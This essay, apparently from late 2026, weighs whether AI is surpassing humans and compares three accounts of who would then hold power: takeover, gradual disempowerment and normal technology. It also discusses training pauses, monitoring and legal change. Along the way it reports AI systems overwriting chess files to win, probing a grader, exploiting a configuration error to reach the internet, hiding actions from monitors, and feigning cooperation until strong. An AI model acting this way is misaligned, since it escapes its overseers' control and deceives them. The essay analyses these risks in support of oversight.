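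The arrangement sometimes fails. When the podcast's host objected that not all mothers respond this way, Hinton agreed and said that bad things happen when they don't. The blog post *Should we align AI with maternal instinct?* suggests that the relationship between a healthy mother and her child may not be a terrible target, but says that developers are very far from being able to hit it precisely. TechCentral.ie objects that the metaphor is sexist and assumes, among other things, that caring is feminine. Hinton's argument would work as well with fathers, so this objection applies more to the name than to the idea.

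According to TechCentral.ie, Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". LeCun wants an employee, and an employer's control depends largely on being able to fire people. An AI's motives would matter less if people could always switch it off; otherwise, they would have to rely on its goodwill, as a baby relies on its mother's. Both men therefore think that safety depends on the AI's motives, though LeCun is much more confident that developers can choose them.

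### Which premises need a scale, and which need evidence

Kelly objects that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, even for sequences of digits, and that this advantage does not protect them.

The five premises require AI to be better than humans at the things that bring power, but none requires a single scale of intelligence. Carlsmith's examples of these things include scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. AI Impacts points out that a calculator is better than anyone at sums but doesn't dominate anyone, so it matters which abilities a system has. Hinton's rule about more and less intelligent things does require a ranking, which may be impossible if abilities are uneven.

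This also means reaching AGI, by any of the threshold definitions, is neither necessary nor sufficient for dominance. A dangerous system could arrive before AGI, as *A Definition of AGI* allows, and a system that matched an educated adult at everything might have no more power than one educated adult.

Even LeCun accepts the prediction that people will build AI much more intelligent than humans. Such systems would plausibly have the means to dominate, provided they can work in groups, keep a plan going for months, and get access to money, computers or equipment. The remaining premises are that the systems will have large-scale goals and that these goals will conflict with ours. Settling them requires evidence about how AI systems behave when power would be useful to them, which studying gorillas cannot provide.

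There is already some evidence for Russell's argument. Rogelberg mentions a study in which AI systems cheated at chess by overwriting the game's files, and the Hugging Face attack was mainly an attempt to learn how a grader worked. In both cases, the systems went beyond what they were supposed to do in order to succeed at a task, as the argument predicts, but neither case shows a lasting ambition to control people. Researchers could test for such an ambition by offering a system extra access that would help with its task in some trials but not in others. A system that takes the access only when it helps is using power as a means to complete its task. If it also takes access that doesn't help, Russell's argument would no longer be enough to explain its behaviour.

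## What would follow if humans were no longer the most intelligent

In 2026 several prominent people claimed publicly that humans had ceased to be the most intelligent agents on Earth, or soon would. They disagreed much more about who would then hold power.

### Claims about ability and claims about power

In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, published in February, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) argues that humans are no longer, or soon won't be, the most intelligent beings on the planet "in any meaningful functional sense". He grants that no single measure of intelligence is beyond dispute and that people still do some mental work better than AI. His evidence is that AI can do things most people can't, such as win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and get top grades in graduate classes. He expects AI's remaining gaps, such as poor long-term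 memory, to close.

Smith adds in his subtitle that humanity's destiny is now "(mostly) out of our hands". His pet rabbit had bitten his finger by accident, and he points out that a tiger would have killed him. From now on, he writes, we will all be sleeping next to a tiger. But although a tiger can kill any one of us, tigers don't control humanity's destiny. Only about 5,000 live in the wild, and people largely decide where. The comparison therefore supports a claim about danger better than one about dominance.

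In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that machine intelligence is starting to exceed that of humans "in transformative ways" but is not directly comparable to it. An AI only has to surpass enough human abilities to be very useful or very dangerous, and the more it surpasses, the harder its capabilities are to judge. Pachocki expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to trick or blackmail people. He also worries that a few people with a large computer could do what once took thousands of experts. He thinks people can still prevent both outcomes, partly by slowing down.

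*'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said all of Geoffrey Hinton's predictions were wrong and called his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity "not grounded on science". Hinton replied in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting a specific event. He said nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing.

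Huang is right that the number doesn't come from data, since there are no past takeovers to count. But Hinton's argument doesn't depend on a precise figure, because a passenger would also refuse to board the bus at 5%. It does require an account of what people would lose by not boarding, and Hinton and Huang probably disagree about that too.

Huang and Hinton disagree less about what AI can do than about whether people will lose control of it. Huang had already said that AGI had arrived, so he accepts that machines have reached roughly human level, but he doesn't accept that people are about to lose control of them. Hinton links greater machine intelligence to loss of control. In November he said that humans are the most powerful beings on Earth because of their brains, and that AI could become more intelligent than people within three to ten years, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala.

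Others gave even shorter timelines. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, said in November that he saw a high risk of people losing control of AI within three years, and already a significant risk within the next six to twelve months (NTV, *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı*, 2026).

### Takeover

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes how an AI could come to dominate. A system that is good at AI research improves itself or its successors, and each improved version makes the next improvement faster. If this happens quickly enough, one system could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and resources large enough to take control of the world. Until then, it would have good reason to appear cooperative.

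In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that such a system's aims would probably be bad for us. Developers train AI systems without being able to specify the aims those systems end up with. Evolution similarly favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would have equally unforeseen aims, and that for nearly all such aims it could find a better use for the Earth's resources than keeping people alive.

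The same lead in AI could be overwhelming if AI improves quickly but mean little if it improves slowly. Suppose two systems' daily research output doubles at the same rate, and one system is three months ahead. If output doubles every four months, the leader does about 1.7 times as much research a day as its rival. If it doubles every week, the leader does about 8,000 times as much.

More than 20 researchers, some of them at AI companies, wrote in September that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They included Hinton, Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports their estimate that, once AI reaches expert level, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers.

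The best objection is that a single system would have to get ahead of everybody else's AI as well as people, and that much of what it needs, such as chip factories and laboratory experiments, takes time however fast it thinks. The best models of late 2026 also come from rival companies and have similar scores on Epoch's index. However, rivals can dominate a third party. European empires fought one another for centuries and still came to rule much of the world. Several AI systems with different aims might similarly leave people with little control, even if none had a decisive advantage over the rest.

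### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which no AI has to seize power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and willingness to fight has to keep them reasonably content, and an employer that needs workers has to offer terms they will accept.

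If machines do the work and the fighting, those pressures weaken. Competition also pushes companies to hand decisions to machines, because a company that insists on human decisions will lose customers to a faster and cheaper rival. Changes in one area speed up changes in others. For example, companies that earn their money from AI can lobby for laws that suit them, and people who no longer earn wages have less money to resist with. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since governments that don't need to tax their citizens have often felt less need to listen to them.

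People might also choose to hand decisions over to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has repeatedly said that it will be better to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI once it far surpasses people. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive less if the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, replied that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

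People can delegate a task without giving up control of its purpose, just as a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. But if nobody drives any more, people will soon lose the ability to take over. After 20 years of relying on AI for diagnosis, a hospital may have no doctors who can tell when the AI is wrong. Its managers would still officially be in charge, but they would have little basis for overruling the system.

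Mills reports that Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes Altman as saying, "I don't want to be a Labrador." He added that companies would have to guard against accidental and intentional transfers of control.

People can have power without being useful to an employer, which is a serious objection to the idea that influence must follow usefulness. Most pensioners don't work, but they vote and own a great deal of property, and governments are often afraid to cut their pensions. If the law still protected human votes and property, people might control an economy in which machines did all the work. But the comparison may not apply to a society made up entirely of pensioners, which has never existed, because pensioners are protected partly by younger people who expect to grow old themselves,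 and by police and soldiers who have parents.

### Normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world over decades while people stay in control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. It takes time for a new method to become a product, for people to adopt the product, and for organisations to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners learned to rearrange the whole building around the motors.

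Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it. An AI might plan a bank's investments better than anyone while having no permission to move money. They suggest controlling AI with methods engineers already use on other systems, such as audits, limited access and automatic shutdowns. They expect people to spend more of their work deciding what AI should do and checking that it does it. They also think comparing AI with people who have no tools is misleading, because humans have always owed much of their power to technology. If AI also makes its users more capable, it need not surpass them.

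This view fits what has happened in many workplaces. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI greatly increased coding activity but had a much smaller effect on releases of finished software.

The main difficulty is that some of AI's effects don't depend on ordinary businesses adopting it, as when agents attacked Hugging Face. AI companies can also adopt their own systems very quickly. According to the September paper that Stan describes, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August. If AI first becomes dominant inside the companies that build it, slow adoption elsewhere will not give much protection. Competition may also weaken safeguards, since a bank that limits its AI's access to money may drop the limit when a competitor profits from dropping its own.

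### Signs that would tell them apart

These accounts differ in who controls the computers, who owns property and has rights in court, and who can stop a system.

| | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | AI systems run on computers from which their owners can't remove them | People own the computers, but AI decides how to use them | People decide what runs and can check it |
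| Property and legal standing | AI systems control assets whatever the law says | Companies run by AI own a growing share of property, and officials follow AI advice | AI acts for a person or company that is legally responsible |
| Stopping a system | People try and fail | People could, but can't afford to | People can, and essential work continues |

Legal ownership can be a misleading sign of who controls an asset. Software can't own a company's shares in its own name, but the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law could already let it control a company in practice. A better test is whether the owners ever overrule the AI that manages the asset.

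Human control of computing power would be little comfort to most people if only three companies held it. OpenAI itself says that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy. A small group could use obedient AI to dominate everyone else, and most humans would then lose power even though no machine with its own aims had taken first place from humanity.

### The pauses of 2026

People did stop AI systems in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

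In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since matched its best rival on Epoch's index, so shelving one release did not hold the company back for long.

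Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

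These decisions are evidence against the claim that humans had already lost control of their future by February, because the companies were able to stop training, and did so at some cost. But the decisions hardly help to choose among the three accounts, since all of them allow for human control at this stage. Bostrom's system would cooperate until it was strong enough not to. In gradual disempowerment, people can stop a system as long as they don't depend on it, and hospitals and pensions don't depend on a system that is still being trained.

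The pauses were also short. If the best scores on Epoch's index rise by 14 points a year, they rise by about 0.4 points in 11 days and 1.6 in six weeks. Fable 5.2 led Gemini 4 Carbon by 3.6 points, so even Anthropic's longer delay might not have lost it the lead. This comparison is rough because a company can keep making progress in other ways while a training run is paused.

Outsiders have little way to check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The blogger believes the schedule did change, because Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. He also notes that the company released new versions of its main products in November and that its shares rose about 7%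 on the morning of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but it does not suggest that investors expected the delay to be expensive.

Help Net Security describes an OpenAI monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity and passes possible problems to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

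People therefore still make the final decision, but they increasingly rely on machines to tell them when one is needed. This fits the normal technology account if people can check those machines, but it would be a sign of gradual disempowerment if they could not.

To check its models, OpenAI has relied heavily on reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Pachocki says this is becoming less dependable, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its secured environments, and some reached the live internet. The company says it found no easy way for them to do this while hiding from its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw earlier in the year that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to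 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified this.

Trying to stop a system that people depend on would give much better evidence. A bank could switch off its AI for a day without warning and see whether its staff can still process payments. Developers could also test whether a model resists shutdown when it can, in an environment where resistance would do no harm.

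### A limit on how much smarter AI may be

On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits that could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports.

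Such a limit needs a scale that includes both people and machines. OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other tests, and calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. If it gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better.

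Companies could use perplexity to compare their models if they agreed on the text and on how to divide it into words, but it is a poor way to compare models with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even fairly small language models at predicting the next word. By this measure, machines overtook humans years before they could do most office jobs. A limit of "twice as good as people" would therefore have banned harmless chatbots, and nobody knows what perplexity a dangerous system would have.

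OpenAI's first threshold avoids much of this problem because it would depend mainly on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, which is closer to the limit's purpose. A model that is far better than people at mathematics may still be safe to use if they can watch and stop it, and a less able model may be unsafe if it evades its monitors.

### What the law would have to change

Most legal systems treat an AI as something that a person or company makes, owns or uses. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes how this treatment could become harder to sustain. If the founder of a start-up gives a team of AI agents a goal and stops supervising them, one might copy data from websites that forbid it and another might mislead investors. A court can't fine the agents because they have no legal personality, but it may also be hard to hold the founder responsible for decisions she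 knew nothing about. Kolt adds that agents may come to make contracts, bring cases to court, and help write and enforce the law.

Governments would have to go much further to treat such a system as a new dominant agent. They could no longer assume that they could control it by giving orders to its owner. They might have to negotiate with it, as they do with a foreign state, and offer it something in return for keeping its promises. Work would shift from safety regulators to the armed forces. Legislators would also have to decide whether a system that drafts laws better than they do should have any say in what those laws are meant to achieve.

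Making this change too early would also create problems. If a court could hold an AI responsible, the company behind it might escape paying for the harm, especially if the AI owned nothing. Letting the AI own property so that it could pay would give it resources of its own, which is one sign of a shift in power. A government could also exaggerate the threat to justify emergency powers, and patients could wait longer for treatments that AI would have helped to find.

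If governments waited too long, they might be unable to act. By then a system might be running payments and power grids, and switching it off could do immediate harm. Constantin reports that Hinton told the Guardian "you don't get a second chance" if AI takes over.

A simple calculation helps with precautions that people can later undo. If p is the probability that the danger is real, a precaution is worthwhile when:

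p > C / (C + L)

C is the loss from taking the precaution when there is no danger, and L is the loss from not taking it when there is. If L is 20 times C, the precaution is worthwhile when p, the probability of danger, is above 1/21, or about 5%. People who disagree widely about the probability of a takeover can therefore agree on a precaution that would do little harm if it proved unnecessary. The calculation is much less helpful for deciding whether to grant AI legal rights, because taking property back from a powerful owner may be impossible.

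Most proposals from late 2026 are reversible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants laws requiring risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies. He also wants speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Tech Trenches reports that he would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful companies can make the risks very small. If Zvi is right, these measures may not be enough, but they would still give people more time to notice a failure.

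Constantin reports that in October about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a global organisation to write rules for confining AI models that can hack and to keep a record of escapes. Such a record would be useful on any of the three accounts. It could show that agents were getting better at escaping, or that staff had stopped checking their monitors. If it showed neither for several years, governments would have better reason to relax than they have now.
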